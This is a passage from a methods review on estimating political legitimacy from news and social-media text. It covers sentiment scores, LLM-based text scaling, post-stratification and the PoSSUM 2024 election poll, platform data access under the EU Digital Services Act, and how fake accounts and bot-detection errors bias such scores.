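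Rybinski and Ring, in *The legitimation of international organizations in the media in Eurasian post-socialist countries*, scored whole articles, whether or not they contained a judgement. They collected 1,255,294 articles from 20 news sites in Russia, Kazakhstan, Belarus, Ukraine, Poland and Hungary, most of them from 2018 to 2020. A program added up the positive and negative words in each article and divided the total by the article's length. They then subtracted the average for that news site, because some sites are gloomier than others. Finally, they estimated how this relative tone varied with mentions of an organisation. In simplified form, for an organisation that an article names *n* times:

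tone = baseline + *b* × (1 + ln *n*) + effect of the topic + effect of naming leading politicians

A positive *b* means that articles naming the organisation are more upbeat than otherwise similar articles, which Rybinski and Ring treat as a sign that the media are legitimising it. The estimate for NATO was 0.006, or roughly six extra positive words per thousand in an article that mentions it once. Most other organisations' estimates were also slightly positive. The World Health Organization (WHO) had the lowest, at about −0.013.

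Health articles as a group were 0.043 below the baseline, more than three times the WHO's own effect. Without the adjustment for topic, the WHO's effect would have included much of the negativity in coverage of COVID-19. Some of that negativity may remain even after the adjustment, since a health article that names the WHO is probably more likely to be about a deadly outbreak than one that doesn't.

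Rybinski and Ring contrast their mostly positive results with Schmidtke's finding that most press judgements of international organisations were critical. Both results could easily be right, because the two studies counted different things. Schmidtke's coders counted only explicit judgements, whereas a cheerful article about a development bank's loan for a new road would raise the bank's tone score without containing any judgement of the bank.

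A low score is just as hard to interpret. Rybinski and Ring acknowledge that articles about the International Monetary Fund may sound negative because its staff forecast a recession, though they argue that such coverage still damages its image. They did not check the tone scores in this collection against human ratings. In earlier checks of the three word lists, correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.44 to 0.93. In countries where the state controls or monitors the press, the score may partly reflect what officials want people to read. With well over a million articles, very small differences become statistically significant. For the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, an effect of 0.0014 was significant at the 5 percent level.

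### Reactions to posts, and scores for a programme

Some analysts don't read what the public writes at all. Warin (2022), in *The World Health Organization in a Post-COVID-19 Era*, collected 46,667 tweets posted by the WHO itself between 2008 and 2021 and counted how people reacted to them. For each day, he calculated:

ratio = retweets / replies

The idea comes from Twitter folklore that a tweet with far more replies than retweets and likes was badly received. A high ratio of retweets to replies therefore suggests agreement, and a low one suggests controversy. Warin's annual totals for the WHO work out to about 16.9 retweets per reply in 2019, 6.4 in 2020 and 3.8 in 2021. He concluded that opinion of the WHO was still more likely to be favourable during the pandemic, but that people challenged it more.

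However, in the same totals, the ratio was already falling before COVID-19, from 29.5 in 2016 to 23.8 in 2017 and 19.7 in 2018. Some of the later decline might have happened without a pandemic, so it is hard to treat the pandemic as a clean natural experiment, as Warin does.

The meaning of a reply may have changed as well. Between 2019 and 2020, retweets nearly quadrupled while replies rose tenfold. A reply lowers the WHO's ratio by the same amount whether it comes from a frightened person asking whether to wear a mask, someone saying thank you, or someone calling the organization corrupt. Retweets are ambiguous too, since people may pass on a health warning just because it is useful.

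Warin also ran a sentiment check on the WHO's own tweets. It could show whether their wording was upbeat on days when retweets sped up, but not whether the replies were hostile. Melchior and de Marcellis-Warin also used a set of 46,667 WHO tweets and the retweet-to-reply ratio to study "popular legitimacy", which they describe as a measure of public trust and support.

The legitimacy of a government programme is even harder to measure. Mahrenbach and Pfeffer (2023), in *Measuring political legitimacy with Twitter*, studied Aadhaar, India's biometric identity programme. People can object to Aadhaar on privacy grounds but accept the government's right to run an identity scheme, or like its convenience but think nobody had the authority to impose it. Mahrenbach, in *Power to the People*, used the press and a million tweets to study how Indians saw the economic opportunities and challenges of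 big data, with Aadhaar as the case. These opinions concern what the programme delivers, so they are closer to specific support than to a belief in its legitimacy.

Some of the support for Aadhaar on Twitter may also not have been genuine. In 2017, Global Voices reported complaints that anonymous "sock puppet" accounts were defending the programme and attacking its critics. If the complaints were right, a score computed from such tweets would partly measure a publicity campaign.

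### From word lists to language models

An analyst starting today would probably ask a language model to place each text on a defined scale. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models to place individual tweets by members of the US Congress on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The models could answer "NA" if a tweet had no political content. To place a senator, they averaged the scores of 100 of that senator's tweets.

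They repeated the exercise with British party manifestos and European Parliament speeches in ten languages, scoring one sentence at a time. The best models' estimates correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks from human coders or, for senators, from votes in Congress. Scoring 900 tweets cost $1.50 with the most expensive model, compared with £1,626 for human raters.

These results are far stronger than Liu and Lee's, but the task is easier. Senators make their ideology plain because they want voters to know it, and each senator contributed the same number of tweets. People who doubt a government's right to rule may never write about it. Le Mens and Gallego didn't test legitimacy, and they warn that estimates like theirs can only be as good as the texts behind them.

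In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Licht, Sarkar and colleagues found that models bunch their numerical ratings on a few values. When asked to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 70B answered 1 or 8 for most of them. An average of such scores could jump if a small change in wording moved many posts from one of these values to another.

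One fix is to use the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. If it gives 6 a probability of 60 percent and 3 a probability of 40 percent, the analyst records 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 instead of 6. Another is to show the model two texts at a time and ask which is more extreme. A statistical model called Bradley-Terry then gives each text a score *z* such that:

probability that text *i* beats text *j* = e^*zᵢ* / (e^*zᵢ* + e^*zⱼ*)

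Both methods did better than asking the model for a number, and probability-weighted scores did best among the prompted methods. Licht and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on as few as 1,000 labelled pairs, and these matched or outperformed the prompted methods. All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and scores from newer models may bunch less.

Pairwise comparison has a drawback for legitimacy in particular. Adding 5 to every *z* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. The scale can show that one post is more hostile to a court's authority than another, but not whether either denies that authority. To tell whether a post does, the analyst needs labels such as "affirms", "denies" and "no judgement", or a classifier trained on delegitimising statements, like the one by Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan.

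Even with perfect labels, the score depends on the formula used to combine them. Suppose 1,000 posts mention a court, of which 60 affirm its authority, 90 deny it and 850 do neither. The balance is (60 − 90) / 150 = −0.20 among posts with a judgement, but (60 − 90) / 1,000 = −0.03 among all posts. If a celebrity trial doubles the number of posts that do neither, the second figure roughly halves although nobody has changed their mind about the court. Publishing all three counts alongside the score would let readers see why it changed.

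Language models also make it easier to repeat Liu and Lee's mistake of picking the best result from many. Besides producing false differences, Baumann and colleagues could hide real ones in 98.1 percent of cases and reverse them in 68.3 percent. A few human labels gave better protection than many model labels. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10 percent.

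A stable score also may not match what people report elsewhere. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) used 348 responses to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. Each respondent, often an organisation such as a business association, had answered survey questions and submitted free text. A recent model, Qwen3.5, used the texts to rate each respondent's concern about safety, rights and explainability from 0 to 5. Its ratings were almost identical across five runs, with agreement above 0.99, but their correlations with the same respondents' survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

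Business associations sounded more worried in their submissions than in their survey answers, by about one point on average. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that organisations tailor what they write to the regulators, customers and competitors who may read it. They also point out that the model rated how prominent a concern was in the text, while the survey measured how strong it was. A legitimacy prompt could easily produce the same mismatch. A lawyer's long, neutral thread about a court's powers might get a higher score than a short post from someone who firmly believes the court has the right to decide.

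## From the people who post to the whole population

Even if an analyst labels every post correctly and combines the labels with a sensible formula, the score only summarises what some people wrote on one platform. Most of the public wrote nothing, so the analyst still has to generalise from the people who posted to the target population, such as all adults in a country.

Pollsters have a milder version of this problem. Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, note that even the best-run American telephone surveys now routinely have response rates below 10 percent. Researchers have adapted pollsters' statistical adjustments to social media.

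### Who uses the platforms and who writes on them

Some of the best recent US figures come from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of citizens around each presidential election. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared the 2020 and 2024 waves. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) all reached a smaller share of people in 2024, though Facebook and YouTube still had the widest reach. TikTok and Reddit grew a little. The share of people who used no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and about 7 points among those under 30.

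Each platform also has its own skew. X and Reddit attract more men and more highly educated people, while women are over-represented on Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok.

People who post differ from the general public much more than people who only read do. About a quarter of American adults use X. In 2024, Pew Research Center's *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram* reported that 65 percent of these users never post, 24 percent ever post about politics, and 14 percent said at least some of their posts are political. So about six in 100 American adults ever post about politics on X, and three or four do so more than a little. The share is larger across all platforms. In Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media*, a survey from June 2025, 33 percent of adults said they occasionally discuss politics on social media and 8 percent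 said they often do.

A small number of accounts write most of the political posts. In a 2019 Pew analysis reported by Courthouse News, 6 percent of American Twitter users with public accounts wrote 73 percent of the tweets about national politics. That figure predates the platform's change of owner, but activity on X is still very uneven. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) cites a Pew finding that the most active 10 percent of users post more than five times a day.

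Much political text doesn't come from ordinary citizens. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) covers posts by Facebook pages, which organisations and public figures typically run. News outlets wrote 43.7 percent of the political posts, and explicitly political pages wrote another 16.3 percent.

Törnberg's figures show that a count of posts can badly misrepresent an electorate. In 2020, Democratic voters led by roughly 45 points among political posts on Twitter. By 2024, Republican voters had a modest lead, even though the platform's users still leaned slightly Democratic. That is a swing of about 50 points, roughly eight times the shift in the national vote, which was about 6 points. Most of the swing came from Democrats who left the platform or stopped posting.

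Törnberg estimated these shares from how often people said they post, and counted anyone who posts several times a day as writing only 20 posts a month. The heaviest posters therefore have less influence on his figures than they have on the platform.

People who strongly prefer one party and dislike the other post the most about politics, and people with mixed feelings post the least. This could bias a legitimacy score even if each party's supporters wrote the same number of posts, because the people who post the least may be the most willing to accept a decision they dislike.

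### Why five million posters can be worth 204 interviews

Even a very large sample keeps these biases. An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 gives the exact error of an average from any group of people, however they came to be in it:

error = correlation between posting and opinion × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × standard deviation of opinion

*f* is the share of the population that the analyst observes. The correlation is zero if people who post hold the same opinions, on average, as people who don't. The standard deviation measures how divided the public is. For a yes-or-no question, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when opinion is evenly split.

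Suppose a country has 250 million adults, and half of them accept a court's authority. If 5 million of the 250 million post about the court, *f* is 2 percent and the square root is √(0.98 / 0.02) = 7. Even if the correlation is just 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 7 × 0.5 = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

Even a correlation as small as 0.01 between accepting the court's authority and posting about it can skew the estimate. It means that 2.14 percent of those who accept the court's authority post about it, compared with 1.86 percent of those who don't. As a result, 53.5 percent of posters accept the court's authority when only 50 percent of the public does.

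A random sample of *n* people from an evenly divided public has a typical error of 0.5 / √*n*, which equals 0.035 when *n* is about 204. The five million posters therefore give an estimate about as accurate as one from 204 randomly chosen people. An analyst who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.044 percentage points, about one-eightieth of the real error.

The error would fall only slowly as more people posted. If ten million people posted and the correlation stayed the same, the error would fall to 2.4 points, the same as for a random sample of about 417 people.

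The real correlation may also be much higher than 0.01. Democrats led by 45 points among political tweets in 2020 but by 4.5 points in the election, which implies an error of about 20 points in each party's share. Counting posts rather than people causes part of that error.

An analyst can't use the identity to correct a score, because calculating the correlation requires knowing what people who don't post think, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

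### Post-stratification

What analysts can do is correct for the differences they can see. *Post-stratification* means estimating opinion within demographic groups, then weighting the groups by their true share of the population. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, call each group a cell and calculate:

estimate = sum of (people in the cell × share of the cell holding the opinion) / total number of people

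Suppose an analyst knows the age of everyone who posts about the court:

| Age group | Share of posters | Share of all adults | Posters in the group who deny the court's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| 45 and over | 20% | 60% | 10% |

Suppose young people make up 80 percent of posters but only 40 percent of adults, and that 30 percent of young posters and 10 percent of older posters deny the court's authority. Among all posters, 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 percent deny it. Weighting the two groups by their share of all adults corrects for the excess of young posters and gives 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 percent.

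Two age groups are too few for a real application, because posters also differ from the public in sex, education, income, race, region and politics. Splitting the population by all of these at once produces a huge number of cells, such as the 117,844 in Cerina and Duch's table of the American electorate. One cell is for Asian women in Wyoming who are 65 or older, have a college degree and a household income of $50,000 to $75,000, and did not vote in 2016. They estimate that it contains 0.06 people. The counts aren't whole numbers because a statistical model had to estimate how each group voted. A sample of a thousand people would leave nearly all of the table's cells empty.

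*Multilevel regression* fills the gaps. Instead of estimating each cell separately, it builds the estimate from the cell's characteristics. Simplified, the model is:

log-odds of choosing a candidate = baseline + effects of state, age, sex, race, education, income and past vote + effects of the state's characteristics

The log-odds is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of that choice. Even if nobody in the sample belongs to the Wyoming cell, the model can estimate it from other people in Wyoming, other women and other people over 65. The model also pulls uncertain effects towards the average, so three unusual people in a small state can't produce an extreme estimate. Simmons and Hare describe this combination, usually shortened to MRP, as the state of the art for estimating opinion in small groups.

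The method assumes that, within each cell, the people in the sample hold the same opinions, on average, as the people who are missing. Statisticians call this assumption *ignorability*. In the table's example, if older people who deny the court's authority mostly stay offline, the true figure in their group might be 20 percent rather than 10. The true national figure would then be 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24 percent. The weighted estimate of 18 percent would be further from the truth than the raw 26 percent, because weighting gives more influence to the older group, whose posters are less representative.

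If an analyst searches for posts that name a candidate, a person's chance of entering the sample depends on the choice the analyst wants to measure. Cerina and Duch added a term to their model to correct for this, and in simulations the corrected model often did about as well as random sampling. Such corrections normally need outside information about how common the opinion is.

They then applied the method to tweets from before the 2020 US election, using crowd workers and language models to infer who had posted the tweets and how those people would vote. Their state-level estimates were about as accurate as those of the polling aggregator FiveThirtyEight. But they published in 2023, nearly three years after the election, and a language model that labels old tweets may have been trained on text that reports the result.

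### PoSSUM and the 2024 US election

Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, ran a fairer test. He conducted five polls during the 2024 presidential campaign and published them at the time. His model was a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have known the result. None of the people in the polls answered a question. The procedure had six steps:

1. **Finding users.** Cerina searched X for people who had posted in the past week. He gave equal weight to a search for posts that named any of the candidates and to searches on trending topics, which bring in people who rarely discuss politics.
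2. **Filtering.** A simple rule dropped users who gave no location. GPT-4o then rejected accounts that didn't seem to belong to a real person living in the United States.
3. **Filling quotas.** The model guessed each remaining user's sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote. If the sample already had enough people of that kind, the program skipped the user.
4. **Inferring answers.** The model read 20 recent posts from each user found through politics and 40 from each of the others, then inferred their characteristics again along with their 2024 vote. Because small changes in wording can change such guesses, Cerina used four prompting strategies for the vote and took the majority answer.
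5. **Modelling.** A multilevel model estimated how each kind of person would vote in each state.
6. **Weighting.** Cerina weighted the cells using census data, to which he had added estimates of how each group voted in 2020.

The final poll, from 17 to 26 October, included about 1,050 users. It gave Donald Trump a 65 percent chance of winning and, across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, predicted every winner correctly except in Nevada. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual margins was 0.97, where 1 means the prediction put the states in exactly the right order from most Democratic to most Republican.

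The poll did worse on other measures. The root mean square error on state margins, which gives large misses extra weight, was 7.3 points. Only 61 percent of the results fell inside intervals that should have contained 90 percent of them. The error was smaller in the seven swing states, at about 3 points, but the poll's ranking of those states was negatively correlated with their actual ranking.

Cerina attributes much of the overall error to the multilevel model. The model pulled estimates towards the average, which made one-sided states look closer than they were. This rarely changes the predicted winner, but it would matter for a legitimacy score, which is meant to measure the level of belief.

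Conventional polls also had large errors. In the states covered by both PoSSUM and the pollster it was compared with, PoSSUM's typical error was 1.1 points lower than YouGov's and 0.5 points lower than New York Times/Siena's, but 2.2 points higher than AtlasIntel's.

PoSSUM's worst failure was with Hispanic voters. It estimated that they had moved 1.1 points towards the Republicans since 2020, while other polls showed an average shift of 18.9 points. Cerina suspects that the model relied on stereotypes and labelled many right-leaning Hispanic users as white. Weighting can't correct this error because the weights depend on the same mistaken labels.

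### How much came from the 2020 results

PoSSUM used past election results at almost every stage. One of its four prompting strategies included the 2020 result in the user's state in the prompt. The quotas, the multilevel model and the final weights all used the 2020 vote too. This is sensible for predicting an election, since most people vote for the same party again, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from reading posts.

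PoSSUM called 50 of the 51 contests correctly in 2024. Only six states voted for a different party than in 2020, so predicting the 2020 winner everywhere would have given 45 correct calls. Adding PoSSUM's estimate of the national swing, 2.5 points towards the Republicans, to every state's 2020 margin would also have given 50, missing only Michigan.

PoSSUM compares worse on the size of its errors. Calculated from official returns, the typical error from copying each state's 2020 margin unchanged is about 5 points, lower than PoSSUM's 7.3. Adding the uniform 2.5-point swing to those margins reduces the error to about 3. The order of the states also changes little from one election to the next, so the rank correlation of 0.97 isn't strong evidence that the posts helped either. PoSSUM also did badly among the swing states, where the 2020 order was a poor guide.

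The posts may have added the information that the country had moved towards Trump, which is useful even though the real swing was 5.9 points. But some of the estimated swing could have come from the language model rather than the posts. Pooling all five polls, Cerina found that PoSSUM had overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s vote by 3.6 points, and he suspects that the model may have been repeating polls from 2023, when minor candidates looked stronger. It could have picked up Trump's standing in the same way. Researchers could check this by giving the model only each person's demographics, as they do with synthetic respondents (survey answers that a model generates for a described person), and measuring how much accuracy it loses without the posts.

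The most important test for measuring legitimacy is whether the estimates follow changes in opinion over time, and PoSSUM's result on this test was inconclusive. Cerina gave only an 18 percent probability that its national estimates rose and fell with the average of other polls. But five small polls are too little data to settle the question, and YouGov's probability on a similar test was only 38 percent.

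The 2024 test is also difficult to repeat. Newer versions of GPT-4o refused so many of the requests for personal characteristics that Cerina kept using the old one. He warns that rerunning the model on the 2024 data wouldn't show how it behaved during the campaign, because these models change over time. A better test would use a new election and a new model, preferably in a country where the parties' support changes more between elections.

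### Why legitimacy is harder than votes

Cerina could adjust PoSSUM's sample to match how every state had voted four years earlier, because officials count votes. Those results were the method's most useful input. An analyst who wanted to use PoSSUM to measure belief in a court's right to decide would have no equivalent, because nobody has ever counted how many people hold that belief.

Weighting the sample by past vote would still help, because it would keep an excess of government supporters from making the public look more content than it is. But people who voted the same way can disagree about whether the court has the right to decide, and the weights would not correct a sample with too many people on one side of that disagreement.

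An old survey might serve as a baseline instead. If a good survey from last year found that 70 percent of adults accepted the court's authority, researchers would only have to use the posts to estimate how that share has changed since. This seems to me the most promising use of online text, but it still requires a survey that people answered honestly. Gilley's survey scores for Egypt, for example, are suspiciously high and would make a poor baseline.

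Guessing a legitimacy belief from someone's posts is also harder than guessing a vote. Every adult either votes for someone or stays at home, so there is always a right answer, and age, race, place and style of speech all help predict it. But many people have no opinion about a court's right to decide. PoSSUM's prompt required an answer to every question, and Cerina's main results include highly speculative guesses. If a model had to answer every question about legitimacy too, it would probably label the government's supporters as accepting its authority and its opponents as not accepting it. Its estimates would then measure specific support, however well the analyst weighted them.

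Researchers can also use election results to identify bad methods. Within weeks of the final PoSSUM poll, Cerina could compare it with 51 official results. There may never be an equivalent result to check a legitimacy score against.

The most serious difficulty is that whether people post may depend on the belief being measured. Ignorability fails if, among people of the same age, sex, education and past vote, those who deny the court's authority are more or less likely to post than those who accept it. Some may post more because they are angry, while others may stay silent because they think posting is pointless or fear the consequences. The analyst doesn't know which tendency is stronger, and so can't even say whether the score is too high or too low.

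The reasons people give suggest that their opinions affect whether they post. Pew Research Center asked American X users who post, but never about politics, why they avoid the subject. About half said posting about it wouldn't make a difference, and 42 percent wanted to avoid criticism or harassment. Among those who do post about politics, 54 percent of Republicans said a major reason was that their views are welcome on X, compared with 33 percent of Democrats. Criticising the government is legal in the United States, so answers may differ in countries where it is not.

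An analyst can at least show how much the conclusion depends on the silent. Let *r* be how many times as likely people who deny the court's authority are to post as people who accept it. Then:

true odds of denial = odds of denial among posters / *r*

Suppose that, after demographic weighting, 30 percent of posters deny the court's authority. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If people who deny it are twice as likely to post as people who accept it, the odds in the whole population are 0.21 and the share is about 18 percent. If they are half as likely to post, the odds are 0.86 and the share is about 46 percent. Publishing the range of 18 to 46 percent would be more honest than publishing 30 percent with a small margin of error.

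Estimates of change over time are safer only if *r* stays constant. If a government starts prosecuting its critics, posts that deny its legitimacy will become rarer whether or not anyone has changed their mind.

### Getting the data in 2026

All of this requires access to posts. Academics could once get them cheaply through a platform's API, a connection that lets a program request data directly. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that Twitter ended free access for academic research in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. During the 2024 campaign, Cerina paid X $100 for every 10,000 tweets. He couldn't afford a random sample of a day's tweets, so PoSSUM started from keyword searches.

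In the European Union, researchers now have a legal claim to some of this data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places special duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population visit each month. Those duties include giving researchers access to data, and companies that break the rules face fines of up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The EU added Reddit to the list of covered platforms in August 2026.

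The law treats public posts and platforms' internal data separately, and researchers apply to the platform for access to public posts. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, and Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of that to its failures on research access. X then proposed a remedy, described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), under which it must give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape (automatically copy) public posts. It has until about mid-January 2027 to do so. A board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, and the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

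Bekavac and Palmieri doubt that access to platform data will be enough. They took part in an audit that used controlled accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research tools. Instagram's tool excluded 49 percent of them because it covers only accounts with enough followers. On TikTok, between 18 and 23 percent of the posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

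Both gaps distort measures of legitimacy. Requiring a minimum number of followers removes ordinary citizens and keeps politicians, journalists and celebrities. The posts that disappear may include some of the angriest statements about those in power, so collecting the data a month late could make the public look more moderate than it was. Demographic weights can't correct for either gap unless the people still in the data hold the same opinions as those missing from it.

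Platforms' internal data could help more, because it can show what outsiders have to guess, such as who reads without posting and which posts moderators removed. The European Commission published detailed rules for researchers' access to this data in July 2025. Its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first requests. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said that regulators had not approved any requests by mid-September 2026. Applicants need data protection plans and secure storage, and have to apply separately for each platform.

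Researchers also have to be studying "systemic risks" to the European Union. These include harm to civic discourse and elections, so a project on trust in European courts might qualify if it were presented as a study of those risks, but a study of whether Egyptians accept their state's right to rule probably wouldn't. A company could buy the data without meeting these conditions, as Bekavac and Palmieri note that X had sold comparable data to anyone willing to spend $5,000 a month.

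## Fake accounts and machine-written posts

Demographic weighting treats every account as one person who means what they post, which is wrong for some accounts. A ministry, a party or a hired firm can run hundreds of accounts together and use a language model to write a different post for each. Ordinary citizens also use language models to write their posts, which distorts a score differently and needs a different remedy.

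### What a small share of fake posts does to a score

Suppose an analyst looks only at posts that affirm or deny a court's authority, and calls the share that affirm it "support". If coordinated accounts wrote a share *c* of those posts, then:

observed support = (1 − *c*) × real support + *c* × support among coordinated posts

If real support is 40 percent and coordinated accounts write 10 percent of the posts, all of them favourable, the estimated support is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46 percent.

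The error in measured support equals *c* × (support among coordinated posts − real support), where *c* is the coordinated share of all posts. A supportive campaign therefore raises measured support more for an unpopular institution than for a popular one. If 10 percent of posts are coordinated and all of them express support, measured support rises from 10 percent to 19 for an unpopular institution, but only from 80 percent to 82 for a popular one. Hostile campaigns distort the estimate more for popular institutions. If the same share of posts all deny the authority of a court with 80 percent support, measured support falls to 72 percent, which looks like a crisis even though no citizen has changed their mind.

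Researchers could solve the equation for real support if they knew *c*, the share of posts that are coordinated, but *c* is hard to measure because operators hide their accounts. If measured support is 46 percent and all the coordinated posts are favourable, real support is 43 percent if *c* is 5 percent and 36 percent if *c* is 15 percent.

A campaign can distort an estimate of public belief without persuading anyone, because the analyst's software collects posts whether or not anybody read them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the operation's content, and the research detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

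The size of the error also depends on whether the analyst counts posts or accounts. In this example, 950 citizens post twice each, and 40 percent of them support the court. An operator then adds 1,000 favourable posts.

| What the operator does | Support, counting accounts | Support, counting posts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% |
| Runs 50 accounts that post 20 times each | 43% | 61% |
| Runs 1,000 accounts that post once each | 71% | 61% |

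Counting accounts rather than posts keeps a few very active accounts from dominating the score, but an operator who knows the method can get around this by opening more accounts. Making 1,000 accounts look like different people takes plausible posts in 1,000 different voices, which a language model can now write very cheaply.

### How analysts find fake accounts

One way to detect bots (automated accounts) is to examine the account rather than its posts. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) trained a detector on 2,432 Twitter accounts that reviewers had labelled as humans or bots. It used 24 features, such as the account's age, its follower counts and whether its owner had filled in the profile. The detector's AUC was 0.977. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human, so guessing would get 0.5. A second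 detector that used only the text of the profile and one post got about 0.83.

Katyal then altered the bots' posts to look more human, for example by removing extra links and hashtags. On the test accounts, the text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the account detector's stayed essentially the same because the changes didn't affect the features it used. Operators also can't change the date an account opened, though they can buy old accounts or wait for new ones to age.

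I am cautious about the 0.977. In this dataset, 46 percent of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with about 1 percent of the bots. Twitter then gave the badge mostly to public figures, so the detector may partly have learned to tell well-known people from obscure accounts, and most citizens who post about a court are obscure.

Analysts can also look for accounts that act together. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes a method that links accounts when they do the same or similar things within a chosen time window, such as sharing the same web address. The link gets stronger with each repetition. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 100 chance of sharing the same web address within the same minute on a given day. If the days are independent, the chance that they do so on five particular days is 1 in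 10 billion. This method can also catch hired people who type every post themselves, whom a search for automation would miss.

But the days often aren't independent. Two members of a pensioners' association who get the same newsletter may share its links at the same time every week. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared identities also produce similar behaviour without a plan to manipulate. A court ruling can prompt thousands of sincere posts within five minutes.

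The operators of fake accounts also adapt. *Beyond Content* (2026) argues that the timing and structure of an account's behaviour are more stable signals than its messages, but *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts changed their posting intervals and imitated the language of genuine communities.

### Who else the filter removes

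Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector flags 90 percent of the bots and 5 percent of the real people. It flags 45 bots and about 48 of the 950 people, so if an analyst deletes every flagged account, more than half of the deleted accounts belong to real people.

If those 48 people are a random selection, this does little harm. If real support is 40 percent and all the bots favour the court, the filter lowers the account-based estimate from 43 percent to just over 40.

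The mistakes are unlikely to be random, because very frequent posters resemble bots. Suppose the 48 people write 20 posts each and the other 902 write two each. The 48 then account for about a third of all genuine posts. If three-quarters of the 48 are critics of the court, deleting the whole group's posts raises support among genuine posts from 35 to 41 percent, even if the filter catches every bot. The analyst has removed some of the most politically active citizens, which makes the court look more accepted than it is among the people who post.

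*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) warns that filtering out bots before an analysis can introduce this kind of bias. It would be safer to publish the score with and without the flagged accounts, and to check a random sample of those accounts by hand.

### How reliable detectors are

For years, most researchers used Botometer, a tool that scores how much a Twitter account resembles a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, ran it on accounts whose owners they knew. In April 2018, at the usual threshold, it classed 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4 percent, possibly because the tool's developers had added those accounts to its training data. It still misclassified 12 percent of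 Nobel laureates and 36 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots, and it missed 61 percent of the real bots in one public collection.

Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a study of the followers of German political parties. The original had classified 9.9 percent as bots during the 2017 election campaign. With the same Botometer threshold in 2019, they got 51.8 percent. They closely inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, along with flagged accounts from other studies. Among the hundreds they checked, they found no bots posing as people to sway opinion. This is strong evidence against the published counts, but it doesn't show that such bots are rare, because they checked the accounts that Botometer flagged rather than the ones it missed.

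Counting the accounts a detector flags is a circular way to estimate how common bots are, because the detector's decisions about doubtful accounts depend on an assumption about how common bots are. One version of Botometer's score assumed that about half of accounts were bots, and another assumed 15 percent.

A high score on test data doesn't prove that a detector works, because the test data may be too easy. Hays and colleagues found that a single yes-or-no question could separate humans from bots with 98 percent accuracy in one of the most widely used datasets. The humans in it had all tweeted the word "earthquake", so a detector could score well by learning how the researchers had collected the accounts. Detectors trained on one dataset did poorly on others. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) calls for harder tests that include very active but genuine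 users and use a different election or platform from the one the detector was trained on.

Detectors of machine-written text have a similar problem. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. The models were given a description of each user and, in half of the versions, examples of how that user had replied in similar discussions. Existing detectors had AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.70 at telling the imitations from the real posts, while new detectors trained on this data reached 0.97. But on posts from real AI-run Twitter accounts, the new detectors reached only about 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for the older ones. These figures are for single posts, and averaging over many posts from one account should help.

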